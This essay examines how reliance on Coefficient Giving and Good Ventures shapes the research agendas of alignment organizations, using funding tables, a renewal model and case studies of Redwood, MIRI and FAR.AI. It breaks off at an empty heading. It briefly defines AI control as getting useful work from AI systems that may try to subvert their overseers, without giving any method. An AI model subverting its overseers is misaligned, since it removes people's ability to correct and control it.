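# How reliance on one dominant funder affects when alignment organizations keep or change their research agendas

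## Who pays for alignment research and how concentrated the money is

Alignment research is the study of how to build AI systems that reliably pursue the goals their designers and users intend, and how to tell when a system does not. It is the technical core of AI safety, a wider field that also includes policy work, security and the training of new researchers.

AI companies and government institutes fund their own alignment research from revenue or taxes. Other alignment research is funded largely by grants. The organizations that depend on grants include independent nonprofit laboratories such as Redwood Research and FAR.AI, university groups, think tanks, groups that publish data on AI progress, such as Epoch AI, and training programs such as MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. Few of these organizations have anything to sell. Theorem, which builds tools for proving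 that AI-written code is correct, began as a research nonprofit and became a startup, but its product has obvious customers, which studies of whether a model would deceive its overseers mostly lack.

Most of the philanthropic money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, researches grants and recommends them to Good Ventures and other donors. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that safety infrastructure of Redwood's kind "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". Berger has an interest in saying so, but the size of the grants makes his claim believable. Redwood received $36 million from Coefficient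 in November 2025, and Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI* page records a three-year grant of $28.7 million to that laboratory two months earlier.

### How a grant is made

A grant usually starts with the funder's staff rather than with an application. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, an investigator (often a program officer, who recommends grants in one area) spots a promising person or group, has a first conversation with them, and writes a short note for senior colleagues. If those colleagues agree, a fuller investigation typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time, or four to six months for a complex or multi-year grant. The investigator asks what the group wants to do, why it would matter, what could go wrong, and how the group would use grants of different sizes.

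The investigator then writes up the case for a manager and senior leadership, who usually decide within two weeks. Occasionally they want substantial changes first, such as a narrower focus or money for an extra hire, and the investigator takes these back to the applicant. The funder's staff can therefore reshape a research plan before approving a grant. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reported that a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the main investigator. Staff took 12 days from the first conversation to approve a $10 million grant to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute.

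The staff who do this work generally cannot pay grantees themselves. Their employer, Coefficient Giving LLC, sends a formal recommendation to one of three kinds of entity: the Good Ventures Foundation, Coefficient's own public charity, or a large charity that hosts donor-advised funds (accounts from which a donor recommends gifts). That entity carries out legal checks, makes the final decision, and pays the grant. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* explains why the money comes from an organization with a different name. More than 99.5 percent of the grants Coefficient conditionally approved have gone on to receive funding, and in most of the exceptions the grantee had asked to cancel or postpone.

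After paying a grant, Coefficient does not by default ask for formal written reports, though the investigator often checks in about every six months. The main reassessment comes at renewal. As the grant nears its end, staff open a new investigation if the grantee is eligible, and look at its progress since the last grant and the case for another. This can be quicker than the first investigation, but staff make a new decision. A laboratory with no other income therefore has to convince a very small number of people, usually within one to three years, that its work is worth funding again.

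### Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures

For years, saying that Open Philanthropy funded a project meant the same thing as saying that Good Ventures funded it. Tuna and Moskovitz had chosen not to build a foundation staff. Instead, as Tuna recalled in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, they worked with GiveWell, an organization that evaluates charities, on a separate project that grew into Open Philanthropy. According to an early page on Open Philanthropy's site, its staff and Good Ventures would assess a grant together, Good Ventures would make the final decision and any payment, and the staff might approach other donors if the two disagreed.

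In practice there were few other donors to approach. Before Open Philanthropy was renamed Coefficient Giving, Good Ventures reported on its website that it had no full-time staff, had paid out $575 million in 2023 on Open Philanthropy's recommendations, and had spent around $4 million on grants in other areas that interested it. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) describes the organization as operating for most of its history "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures". The donors also help govern Coefficient Giving. Its *Our Structure* lists Tuna as chair of the boards of both entities that employ most of the staff, and Moskovitz as a member of both boards.

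The two statements are no longer equivalent, partly because other donors have contributed money. When it announced its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that over $100 million of its 2024 giving came from donors other than Good Ventures. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports over $200 million from such donors in 2025, out of a total of more than $1 billion.

The other reason is that Good Ventures now turns down work that its advisers at Coefficient Giving want funded, which became visible when it withdrew from some areas in 2024. Coefficient's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) acknowledges "outstanding" opportunities that Good Ventures chooses not to fund, such as some conservative groups working on AI policy, which then have to find money elsewhere.

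Good Ventures' share of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced was in dispute as early as November 2024, in a forum thread that begins with *lukeprog's Quick takes* (lukeprog, 2024). Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, was writing to correct what he saw as misconceptions about his employer. A critic of the funder replied that people should stop saying "OP is funding X", because grantees need to know what Good Ventures will pay for. Muehlhauser agreed about the phrase. The critic also thought Good Ventures supplied around 95 percent of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, but Muehlhauser said this was untrue, including for his own team.

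If all outside money counts, the later totals support Muehlhauser. Coefficient's giving grew by over 50 percent in 2025, which implies a 2024 total of about $650 million, and $100 million of outside money is about 15 percent of that. But the critic wanted to exclude money that the outside donors would have given anyway, and no published figure does that. Good Ventures also probably supplied a larger share of the AI safety money than of the total, because most of the outside money went to global health. When Open Philanthropy became Coefficient, The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that outside donors had given more than $300 million on its advice over two years, mostly to that cause.

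The 99.5 percent approval rate is weak evidence on this question. It covers only grants that Coefficient had already approved internally, and staff have little reason to advance a grant they know a donor will refuse. A donor's preferences could therefore strongly constrain grantmaking even if the donor almost never rejected a grant.

### The 2025 figures

There are two common ways to express concentration. A *funder share* is the fraction of an organization's yearly income that comes from one funder, and the same fraction can be worked out for a whole field. The *concentration index*, which economists call the Herfindahl index, takes every funder's share, squares it and adds up the squares:

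H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index is 1 when there is a single funder and 1/*n* when there are *n* equal funders, so ten equal funders would give 0.1. Squaring the shares makes large ones count for much more than small ones.

The most convenient data are in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of the field's grantmakers. Manifund is an online grants platform and one of the smaller funders listed. The November 1, 2026 edition gives these amounts for 2025, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

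| Funder | What it is | 2025 giving ($ million) | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Adviser to Good Ventures and others | 409 | 72.2% | 0.522 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to wealthy donors | 60 | 10.6% | 0.011 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant process then funded by Jaan Tallinn | 35 | 6.2% | 0.004 |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit grantmaker | 30 | 5.3% | 0.003 |
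| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | about 15 | 2.6% | 0.001 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 1.8% | under 0.001 |
| Manifund | Open grant platform | 6 | 1.1% | under 0.001 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Fund for small, early grants | 1.2 | 0.2% | under 0.001 |
| Total | | about 566 | 100% | 0.54 |

Coefficient's share is 72 percent and the index is 0.54, which makes the field slightly more concentrated than one with two equal funders. Coefficient's share squared accounts for 0.52 of the index, so errors in the small rows hardly affect it. The result depends mostly on how one counts Coefficient's funding in the first row.

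That row could overstate or understate Coefficient's share. Manifund added up two public grant lists, one of $324 million for work on advanced AI and one of $85 million for a fund covering global catastrophic risks more broadly. Gertler (2025), of Coefficient, explains in *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving* that the broader fund also supports work unrelated to AI, including the effective altruism community (a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good). Without that fund, Coefficient's share falls to 67 percent and the index to 0.48. But the public lists also leave out some grants. Coefficient says it committed $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, which is more than the total of the first list, and Manifund could find no total for the unpublished grants. The lists also change. The broader fund's 2025 total dropped from $97 million to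 $85 million in two weeks of September 2026, apparently because staff had re-dated or reclassified some grants.

Some money in the other rows is counted twice. For example, the Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some grants through Manifund, though these came to only $1.75 million in 2025. The fund's $15 million total is an estimate because it publishes no yearly accounts. Astralis, a foundation that pools money from over a dozen donors, has no 2025 figure. It deployed more than $30 million in its first 18 months, but it's unclear how much of that fell in 2025. The table does not include the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy nonprofit that gave $7 million in grants.

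Leaving out Coefficient's broader fund, assigning all of the Astralis money to 2025, and adding the Future of Life Institute resolves every doubt against the claim of concentration. Coefficient still supplies about 63 percent of the listed money, and the concentration index is about 0.42. The finding that one adviser directs most of the listed money therefore holds, but the figures are uncertain in the second digit.

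A bigger limitation is that the table deliberately covers only grantmakers, so it leaves out the salaries of safety teams inside AI companies and most government spending. For instance, the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is a pooled fund of over £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. A researcher who could soon move to a company's safety team depends less on Coefficient's opinion than the 72 percent figure suggests, though the researcher's current employer may depend on it entirely.

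The figures also cover AI safety in general, not just alignment research. Coefficient reports its technical safety grants separately, at $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025, but most of the other funders publish nothing comparable. The first row counts all the money Coefficient advises on, including money from donors other than Good Ventures. If outside donors had supplied a fifth of Coefficient's AI safety money, as they did of its giving overall, Good Ventures would account for about 58 percent of the table's total. The true figure is probably higher, because so much of the outside money went to global health. Coefficient's share is the relevant number for a grantee worried that a program officer will lose faith in its work, and Good Ventures' share is the relevant one if the worry is that Moskovitz and Tuna will.

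On either count, Good Ventures was a dominant funder in 2025, in the sense that others could not have replaced its money within a year or so. The other grantmakers in the table gave about $157 million in total, and would have had to give 3.6 times as much to make up for the loss of Coefficient Giving's $409 million. In October 2025, while asking other donors to join, Coefficient called itself and Good Ventures "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and said that others could correct its blind spots.

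### A concentrated field and a dependent organization

A field's funding can be concentrated without every organization in it depending on the main funder. Suppose one funder supplies 70 percent of the combined income of ten laboratories with equal budgets. It might pay 70 percent of each laboratory's costs, or it might pay all the costs of seven and nothing for the other three. Funding is equally concentrated in both cases, but in the second, three laboratories could continue as before if the funder withdrew, while seven would have to replace all their income or close.

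An organization can be close to a funder without relying on it for most of its operating budget. GiveWell, which works on global health and not on alignment, helped create Open Philanthropy, and few organizations have had closer ties to Good Ventures. Yet GiveWell says it caps support from Coefficient and Good Ventures at 20 percent of its operating expenses (GiveWell 2017, since updated). The cap does not cover the much larger sums that Good Ventures gives to the charities GiveWell recommends.

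BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses and now makes small grants, received $25.6 million from Coefficient in 2025 as unrestricted support over three years. Its chief executive said in September 2026 that it had raised $71 million in total. Manifund records both figures, which put the grant at 36 percent of the total. This is a rough lower bound on Coefficient's contribution rather than a precise share, because the total covers several years and may include other Coefficient money. Still, the figures suggest that a large Coefficient grantee can have substantial support from elsewhere.

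For laboratories that do alignment research, public grant announcements give the size of each grant but not the laboratory's total income, so they don't show how much it depends on one funder. Redwood's $36 million grant and the more than $70 million over two years that Coefficient's staff recommended for it in 2026 are large, but we can't calculate their share of Redwood's income without knowing the total. Coefficient says that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from a single source. However, it was seeking co-donors at the time, and some of those grantees may be far from that goal.

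A research agenda is a line of work with a stated problem, a method and a reason to expect that it helps. An organization that depends on a dominant funder may keep its agenda too long or drop it too soon. It may continue despite disappointing results because the funder still likes the idea, renewal looks safe, and nobody inside has much to gain by stopping. Or it may abandon a good agenda because a program officer has left or the donor's view has shifted, and switch to one that its own researchers believe in less. Both mistakes are hard to see from outside, because good laboratories also persist through bad years and abandon ideas that fail. To tell the difference, one would have to know what the same researchers would have done with a different funder.

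## Why a dependent organization keeps a favored agenda or drops an unfavored one

An organization can keep a weak agenda or abandon a strong one because its income depends on which agenda it pursues. A small model illustrates how this can happen, though nobody has fitted it to data.

### A model of renewal

Suppose an organization works on agenda A and is considering a switch to agenda B. Its researchers value a period of fully funded work at vA on A and vB on B. One funder supplies a share s of the organization's income and will renew its grant with probability rA if the organization stays with A and rB if it switches to B. The rest of the income, 1 − s, arrives either way. Switching agendas reduces the value of the work by k.

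If the organization stays, it can expect to keep a fraction 1 − s + s·rA of its income. Assuming that the value of its research rises and falls in proportion to its income, it does better to pivot only if

vB(1 − s + s·rB) − k > vA(1 − s + s·rA)

In this example, the new agenda is better (vA = 1, vB = 1.3), but the funder prefers the old one (rA = 0.9, rB = 0.5), and k is 0.1. An organization that gets 90 percent of its money from this funder keeps the old agenda, because staying is worth 0.91 and pivoting is worth 0.615. At 30 percent, it narrowly favors pivoting. The two options are equally good at about 36 percent.

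In the reverse case, the old agenda is better (vA = 1.3, vB = 1), but the funder has lost interest in it (rA = 0.2) and likes the new one (rB = 0.9). The cost of changing is the same.

| Case | Funder share | Value of staying | Value of pivoting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New agenda better, funder prefers the old | 0.3 | 0.970 | 1.005 | Pivots |
| New agenda better, funder prefers the old | 0.9 | 0.910 | 0.615 | Stays |
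| Old agenda better, funder prefers the new | 0.3 | 0.988 | 0.870 | Stays |
| Old agenda better, funder prefers the new | 0.9 | 0.364 | 0.810 | Pivots |

When the funder's share is 0.3, the organization picks the better agenda in both cases, and at a share of 0.9 it picks the worse one in both. Dependence therefore pulls the organization toward whichever agenda the funder is more likely to renew, whether that means keeping its current agenda or dropping it. The harm comes from a large share combined with a gap between the two renewal probabilities. If the funder were equally likely to renew either agenda, say with probability 0.7, the organization in the first case would pivot even at a share of 0.9.

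The cost of changing agendas, k, discourages every move, good or bad. If k were zero, the organization in the first case would move to the better agenda at any funder share up to about 0.55. In the reversed case, the same cost helps the organization keep the better agenda, but only slightly when the funder's share is high. With 90 percent of its income at stake, the organization would keep the better agenda only if k exceeded about 0.55, more than five times the assumed figure.

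The model's most important omission is that the funder may be right. Its renewal probabilities represent only the funder's preferences, but a program officer who has watched several laboratories fail at agenda B has information that the researchers lack. The researchers ought to lower their estimate of vB when they hear that officer's doubts. If they then drop B, they are correcting their estimate, even if they appear to be giving in to the funder. Their own value estimates could also be wrong for ordinary reasons, such as pride in past work.

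The assumption that other income stays the same is doubtful too. Smaller funders may copy the dominant funder's judgment, which would make the organization more dependent than it appears from its accounts, or they may step in when the dominant funder leaves. Research also doesn't shrink smoothly with income, because a laboratory that loses 90 percent of its income probably closes. If it closes, staying is worth 0.9 and pivoting 0.55 in the first case, so the pressure to stay is stronger than in the table.

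Tham (2020) studied researchers whose grant renewals were delayed at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. In the two years around a delay, the affected laboratories cut their spending by over 20 percent in an average month and by over 90 percent at the lowest point. Most of the cut was in payments to employees. Spending fell less where the scientist had other grants. A final refusal would presumably do more harm than these temporary interruptions.

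The model also assumes that the organization knows the renewal probabilities, which it usually has to guess. The organization may have reserves that would keep it running if the funder refused to renew. Its researchers can leave for an AI company, which is a third option besides staying and pivoting.

### What it costs to change direction

Much of the difficulty of changing a research agenda comes from staffing. A laboratory hires researchers who are good at one method, and when it changes methods it must retrain them or let them go. Redwood lost several researchers with each of its early changes of subject. A group known among researchers for one kind of work also has little standing when it starts another. Half-finished experiments may be worth almost nothing if nobody completes them.

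No one has measured these costs for alignment research. The nearest evidence is *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020), in which Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, estimated how much money it takes to get NIH scientists to work on something different. Most NIH grants go to projects scientists propose themselves, but the agency also issues targeted calls for work on a narrow topic, such as brain tumors in children. The calls in the study typically set aside $2 million to $3 million each (Myers, 2019, *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*).

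Myers knew how much money each call offered and which scientists applied. Myers estimated how far each scientist would have to move from past work by comparing the text of the call with the scientist's earlier publications. The algorithm used for this scores two documents as similar when both make heavy use of the same rare topics. Some scientists applied for money to work on distant topics and others did not, and from these choices Myers inferred how much extra funding would make up for a given change of direction.

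Scientists would have to expect roughly $4 million to change their work by 30 percent, a common amount of change in the data. That is more than the NIH awards under any of its usual grants. Equivalently, a change of one standard deviation takes a fourfold increase in funds. An abstract of the 2018 draft, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put this increase at $1 million a year.

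A standard deviation is not a big change, as an example in Myers's online appendix to *The Elasticity of Science* shows. For a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, a trial of a dengue vaccine in monkeys would be an unusually close next project, and a trial of a vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV would be about average in closeness. The fourfold increase would make up for doing the HIV-relative trial instead of the dengue trial.

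Familiarity also mattered far more than money in the decision to apply. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top percentile of similarity to a call had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

Part of this price may reflect how unattractive the topics are rather than the cost of changing to them. NIH staff told Myers that they use targeted calls to fill gaps in the agency's portfolio, which tend to be subjects that scientists already like less. Congress also influences the calls, and its requests tend to follow scientific opportunity, which pushes the calls toward more attractive topics.

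Myers also compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated budget limits. The winners published more, and their publications were closer to the subject of the call, but both effects faded after four to five years. This suggests that a funder can change scientists' direction temporarily more easily than permanently. An alignment laboratory that changes its agenda to please its funder might likewise return to its old one if the money stopped, though by then it would have hired different people.

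NIH scientists have better alternatives than alignment nonprofits that depend on one funder. Most have a post at a university or hospital, and they can ignore a targeted call and apply for an ordinary grant. Myers therefore measured what it takes to attract people with good alternatives. A dominant funder that might not renew 90 percent of a laboratory's income has much more leverage than an agency offering extra money. The equipment costs of changing agendas also differ. A single piece of biomedical equipment often costs over $100,000, while an alignment laboratory can rent most of its computing power and use it for the next project. But Myers also attributes the difficulty of changing to specialized knowledge, personal preferences and social influence, and there is no obvious reason why these should be weaker among alignment researchers.

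In the published study, the targeted calls drew more productive applicants, which may have more than offset the added cost of steering scientists. Myers was struck that almost no funder pays scientists simply to change subject, since grants nearly always have to produce papers. An unrestricted grant, which the recipient may spend on any of its work, can pay for such a change, and this mattered for Redwood.

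### Which came first, the pivot or the money

Redwood Research depended heavily on Open Philanthropy from the start and still changed its research subject more than once. Open Philanthropy recommended four grants to Redwood totaling $9.42 million in 2021, and in August 2022 it added $10.7 million over 18 months. As of early 2023, Redwood's only other publicly known sizable grant was $1.27 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so Open Philanthropy accounted for about 94 percent of this funding.

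Redwood's first project was on adversarial training, which aims to make models more reliable, and in September 2022 its staff wrote that they had fallen well short of their target. They had also taken up interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, but by early 2023 they were moving away from that as well. Open Philanthropy gave Redwood another $5.3 million in June 2023, according to Longterm Wiki's *Redwood Research — General Support (2023)* (2026). That December, Redwood released its first paper on AI control, which became its main subject. AI control is the study of how to get useful work safely from AI systems that may be trying to subvert their overseers.

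Open Philanthropy's grants to Redwood came before the pivot to control and were all for general support, so Redwood could spend them on a new subject without first asking for a new grant. The $36 million from Coefficient Giving came in November 2025, almost two years after the paper. Judging by the dates, Redwood did not wait for a large control grant before working on control.

In the model, an organization that gets 94 percent of its funding from one funder can switch to the better agenda if it expects the funder to support it whatever it works on. With the first set of numbers and this share, it switches as long as its chance of renewal afterward is above about 76 percent. Disappointing results on the old agenda would lower that threshold, because they reduce both the agenda's value and the odds that anyone will renew it.

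Redwood had reasons for confidence in early 2023. One of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives sat on its board, and many of the funder's staff worked from an office that Redwood ran. Redwood's leaders could have learned informally what the funder thought of a new idea, so the public dates don't rule out that the funder encouraged them privately. These ties also make it harder to treat the later grants as an independent judgment of the research.

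By 2024 some people doubted that Redwood could still get money from Open Philanthropy. One critic of the funder, whose own organization could no longer get its support, guessed that Redwood would be refused if it applied, but was quite unsure. The critic had a grievance and no inside knowledge of a decision. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, has recalled that after the control paper its leaders seriously considered disbanding anyway and going to work at AI companies.

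The $36 million grant shows that the guess was wrong about 2025, though it may have been right about 2024. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) describes Redwood as running on that grant, so the pivot succeeded without making the organization visibly less dependent. Outsiders are also most likely to hear about successful pivots like this one, because a laboratory that moved to an unfunded subject and then closed would leave much less of a record.

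The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organizations in the field, worked for years mainly on mathematical questions about how an ideal reasoner would think and decide. Open Philanthropy gave it $500,000 in 2016 but published strong reservations about this research. MIRI kept its agenda, and Open Philanthropy's view of it became somewhat more favorable. In 2017 the funder gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, partly because one of the institute's results had impressed an outside reviewer. In 2020 it recommended a further $7.7 million over two years, some of it from a second donor.

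MIRI began to change its strategy at the end of 2020, when it announced that a line of research it had started in 2017 had largely failed. It gave that failure as the reason for the change. MIRI had received its largest grant from Open Philanthropy less than a year earlier, so losing that money cannot have caused the decision. In January 2024, MIRI put policy work and public communication ahead of technical research because it believed alignment research was going too slowly to succeed in time.

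The later change is harder to interpret. By 2024 the same critic listed MIRI among the groups that Open Philanthropy would no longer fund. If so, MIRI had no grant left to lose by displeasing Open Philanthropy, which might have made it easier to turn to blunt public warnings. MIRI had also always had many individual donors, and in the model an organization can follow its own judgment when the funder provides a smaller share of its money. But MIRI's leaders had been publicly pessimistic about alignment for some time, and might well have made the same choice with Open Philanthropy's support.

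The allegation about FAR.AI is different because it concerns direct pressure. The critic wrote in 2024 that the laboratory had been unhappy with Open Philanthropy for pushing it away from the intellectual work it considered important and toward programs that bring new people into the field. This was a secondhand impression, offered without details, and FAR.AI has not confirmed it publicly. Its silence is little evidence either way, since a grantee would have good reason to keep quiet about such pressure.

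The grant records are mixed. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Alignment Research Projects (July 2024)* reports that Open Philanthropy recommended $680,000 for several alignment projects in July 2024. The grant funded research, but it went to independent researchers mentored by Ethan Perez, so it could also count as talent development. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — FAR Labs Office Space* records a separate $280,000 for a shared office in Berkeley for people working on AI safety.

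The sums grew much larger in 2025. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Field Building (2025)* lists $6.65 million over two years for events and outreach. The three-year, $28.7 million grant that September was mainly to expand the technical research team, but it also paid for an internship and fellowship program and a governance team, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*. FAR.AI planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, train at least 20 fellows annually, and hold three alignment workshops a year instead of two.

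A funder that wanted only talent programs would not have paid to double the research staff. This counts against a strong version of the allegation, at least for 2025. It doesn't settle what happened in 2024, because grant records leave out what the funder asked for in conversation. FAR.AI's history also fits the model poorly, because the laboratory added programs to its research and did not have to choose between them. A funder can still change an organization's priorities by paying for new programs, without threatening its agenda, since the programs take up managers' time even when they come with their own money.

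The two Coefficient grants to FAR.AI recorded for 2025 total $35.3 million. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), FAR.AI's own announcement, names Coefficient as one of five principal supporters and says that a broad funding base protects the organization's independence. Unless FAR.AI raised far more than $30 million, the other four supplied a small part of the total.

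### Whether the money discourages ambitious work

All three organizations already had a relationship with the funder. A researcher choosing a first agenda has no such relationship and may avoid an ambitious agenda from the start. In 2026 Dan Braun complained that "job and funding incentives are biased against research ambition" and praised people who had taken the risk anyway. Braun works on interpretability and had a stake in the matter, because the ambitious work Braun considered worth doing included some interpretability, along with deep learning theory and agent foundations (the mathematical study of idealized agents, much of it by MIRI).

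Shlegeris replied that this was true of jobs, because AI companies push people toward problems that matter to the companies now, but not really of funding. Shlegeris could not think of an ambitious direction that deserved stronger incentives, and thought that interpretability had probably been bad for the field because its researchers could have worked on other things. Shlegeris leads one of the funder's largest grantees, whose agenda competes with the ones Braun had listed. But the reply is also an argument for the funder to be selective. If most ambitious proposals are poor, a funder with good judgment would be less likely to fund them.

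Max Nadeau, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, replied that he or she could quickly think of around $40 million in grants from the previous year for one kind of ambitious work, in which people who know the alignment literature well use mathematical methods to seek stronger assurances of safety. That is about a quarter of what Coefficient committed to technical safety in 2025, although the two figures cover different periods. Nadeau was defending an employer, but wrote that the figure limits how strong the bias could be without settling whether one exists. Coefficient has also committed up to $160 million to Resolution, which *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes as seeking higher-confidence alignment, with Coefficient as its only initial funder.

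Braun then narrowed the complaint. All the directions on the list had some funding, and the larger sacrifice was in pay. Steven Byrnes, an independent researcher on the list, could probably earn ten times as much by doing less ambitious safety work at an AI company. The remaining complaint was that ambitious proposals are hard for a grantmaker to evaluate, because they often have no good short-term milestones and the people behind them may have no conventional record. Braun thought that any research field probably has this problem, that Coefficient was trying to overcome it, and that more varied sources of money would help.

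Another participant in the discussion, who had seen a lot of grantmaking but had not been present for such decisions, thought that only a few dozen people could seriously assess these proposals. Those people tend to have strong views and favorite research directions. If that is correct, a researcher with an ambitious idea is less likely to have a grant renewed, even by a funder that wants to support ambitious work, because the grant may end before the project has results that outsiders can judge.

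## How grantees guess what the funder wants

A researcher may never propose an ambitious idea because they guess the funder wouldn't want it. This is an example of *anticipatory conformity*, which means changing one's work or words to fit what one guesses a funder wants, without being asked. It is hard to document because there is no refusal to record.

### From a signal to a missing proposal

Grantees guess what a funder wants from its calls for proposals, and may assume that any topic not listed is unwelcome. They also look at published grants, which show what the staff have liked before, and pay attention to casual remarks, especially in a field where funders and grantees attend the same events and sometimes share offices. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the discussion forum LessWrong, worked on two programs meant to help other donors fund the field.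 He wrote in 2024 that Open Philanthropy had discouraged this work over the years, and that he had mostly picked this up from conversations with its staff and people close to them.

A rejection without reasons is hard to interpret. In November 2024 Muehlhauser wrote that Open Philanthropy turned down the vast majority of the opportunities it came across, sometimes because another funder was a better fit and sometimes because staff had other priorities that quarter. He thought most of the guesses he had heard about its reasons were wrong. If he was right, some grantees are changing their work to suit preferences the funder doesn't have.

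Moskovitz has deliberately told outsiders less about his reasoning. He wrote that he would not explain specific decisions, because critics used any extra information against him, and that he would "choose to be less legible instead". A listener quoted the remark in the comments on *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, a podcast episode in which Habryka criticized the funder.

Grantees' mistaken beliefs that a funder is hostile tend to outlast mistaken beliefs that it is friendly, because a grantee that expects a refusal may not apply. Suppose a laboratory thinks the roughly 20 hours an investigation would take are worthwhile only if the chance of success is at least 10 percent. The true chance is 30 percent, but the laboratory guesses 5 percent, so it doesn't apply and never learns that it was wrong. A laboratory that made the opposite mistake would apply, receive a refusal and lower its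 estimate.

An existing grantee may also worry that an odd proposal will make a program officer doubt its judgment when its main grant comes up for renewal. It can avoid that risk by proposing something close to what the funder already supports and keeping the odd idea for later.

The funder then receives mostly proposals that resemble its past grants. Its staff may reasonably conclude that little else is worth funding. If they write the next call for proposals around the same topics, applicants will have more reason to guess that the funder wants work like its past grants.

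Some of this adaptation is harmless. In a discussion started in 2025 by Ozzie Gooen, a researcher in the effective altruism community, an employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism said it was very standard for projects to adapt their pitches to funders with different goals. The employee worked on the center's online forum and did not run it to maximize career changes, even though Open Philanthropy cared about careers. A pitch can stress the results a funder cares about without changing the work, but it does harm if it hides a disagreement the funder would have wanted to know about.

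### Prendergast's model of the yes man

The economist Canice Prendergast showed in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) that people may tell a judge what the judge already believes, even if the judge doesn't like flattery. In the paper's model, a firm wants a worker to put effort into finding something out, such as whether a project is worth pursuing. Nobody can check the answer against an objective measure, so the firm compares the worker's report with the manager's own impression and pays the worker more when the two are close.

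Rewarding workers for reports that agree with their manager's view encourages effort, because a worker who investigates carefully will tend to reach similar conclusions to a manager looking at the same project. But a worker who has some idea of the manager's opinion can earn the same reward by moving the report toward it, and the firm cannot reward careful work without also rewarding this conformity. Prendergast found that a firm may do better to drop incentive pay altogether so that its workers stay honest, and that the wish to conform is likely to make decision-making more centralized.

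A program officer judging alignment research is in a similar position to the manager. Few results obtained during a grant show whether an agenda will help with much more capable AI systems, so the officer has to rely on personal judgment, and the grantee usually knows something about the officer's views.

Suppose a grantee privately rates an agenda at 4 out of 10 and knows the funder rates it at 8. The grantee cares equally about being truthful and about agreeing with the funder, so it reports 6. The funder averages the report with its own rating and settles on 7. If the grantee had reported 4, the funder would have settled on 6.

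More generally, let *g* be the grantee's honest estimate, *f* the funder's, and *w* the fraction of the distance that the grantee moves toward the funder. The report is

r = (1 − w)g + wf

and the funder's average of its own opinion and the report is

(f + r)/2 = [(1 + w)f + (1 − w)g]/2

If *w* is 0.5, the grantee's honest estimate makes up a quarter of the final figure instead of half. If *w* is 1, the grantee only repeats the funder's opinion.

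Consulting more grantees doesn't solve the problem if they all shade their reports in the same direction. Suppose the funder's estimate is 8, and three grantees with honest estimates of 2, 4 and 6 each report a number halfway between their own estimate and the funder's. They would report 5, 6 and 7. If the funder averaged those reports with its own estimate, it would get 6.5, whereas honest reports would have given it 5. It would also be overconfident, because the reports are only half as far apart as the honest estimates.

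A funder that expects shading can correct for it. If it knows that *w* is 0.5 and that the grantee knows its rating is 8, it can infer an honest estimate of 4 from a report of 6. But the correction fails if the grantee has misjudged the funder. If the same grantee wrongly believes that the funder's rating is 2, it will report 3, and a funder correcting for shading toward 8 would infer an honest estimate of −2, which is off the scale. If most guesses about the funder's reasons are as poor as Muehlhauser thinks, the funder could not safely make this correction.

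Economists have also disputed whether incentives must have this effect. Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, show that a well-designed contract can get the worker both to make an effort and to report truthfully. So whether people conform depends on how the judge rewards them. This is little immediate help to a grantee, though, because a funder that decides renewals at its discretion has not committed to such a contract.

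A grantee can also pander without being selfish. In *Pandering to Persuade*, Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013) consider an adviser who knows how good several projects are. The adviser wants the same thing as the person deciding, except that the adviser places no value on what the decider could do instead of choosing any of the projects. When that alternative is moderately attractive, the adviser leans toward projects that look better once recommended, even when both would gain more from a different one.

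The projects that look best when recommended are not always those with the highest average value. Suppose one project is always worth 5, and another is equally likely to be worth 0 or 9, for an average of 4.5. An honest adviser would recommend the second only when it was worth 9, so a recommendation makes it look better than the first. By the same logic, a grantee who shares a funder's goals may pass over its best idea for one the funder will find easier to believe in, because the funder could spend the money elsewhere.

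### What the funder's critics report

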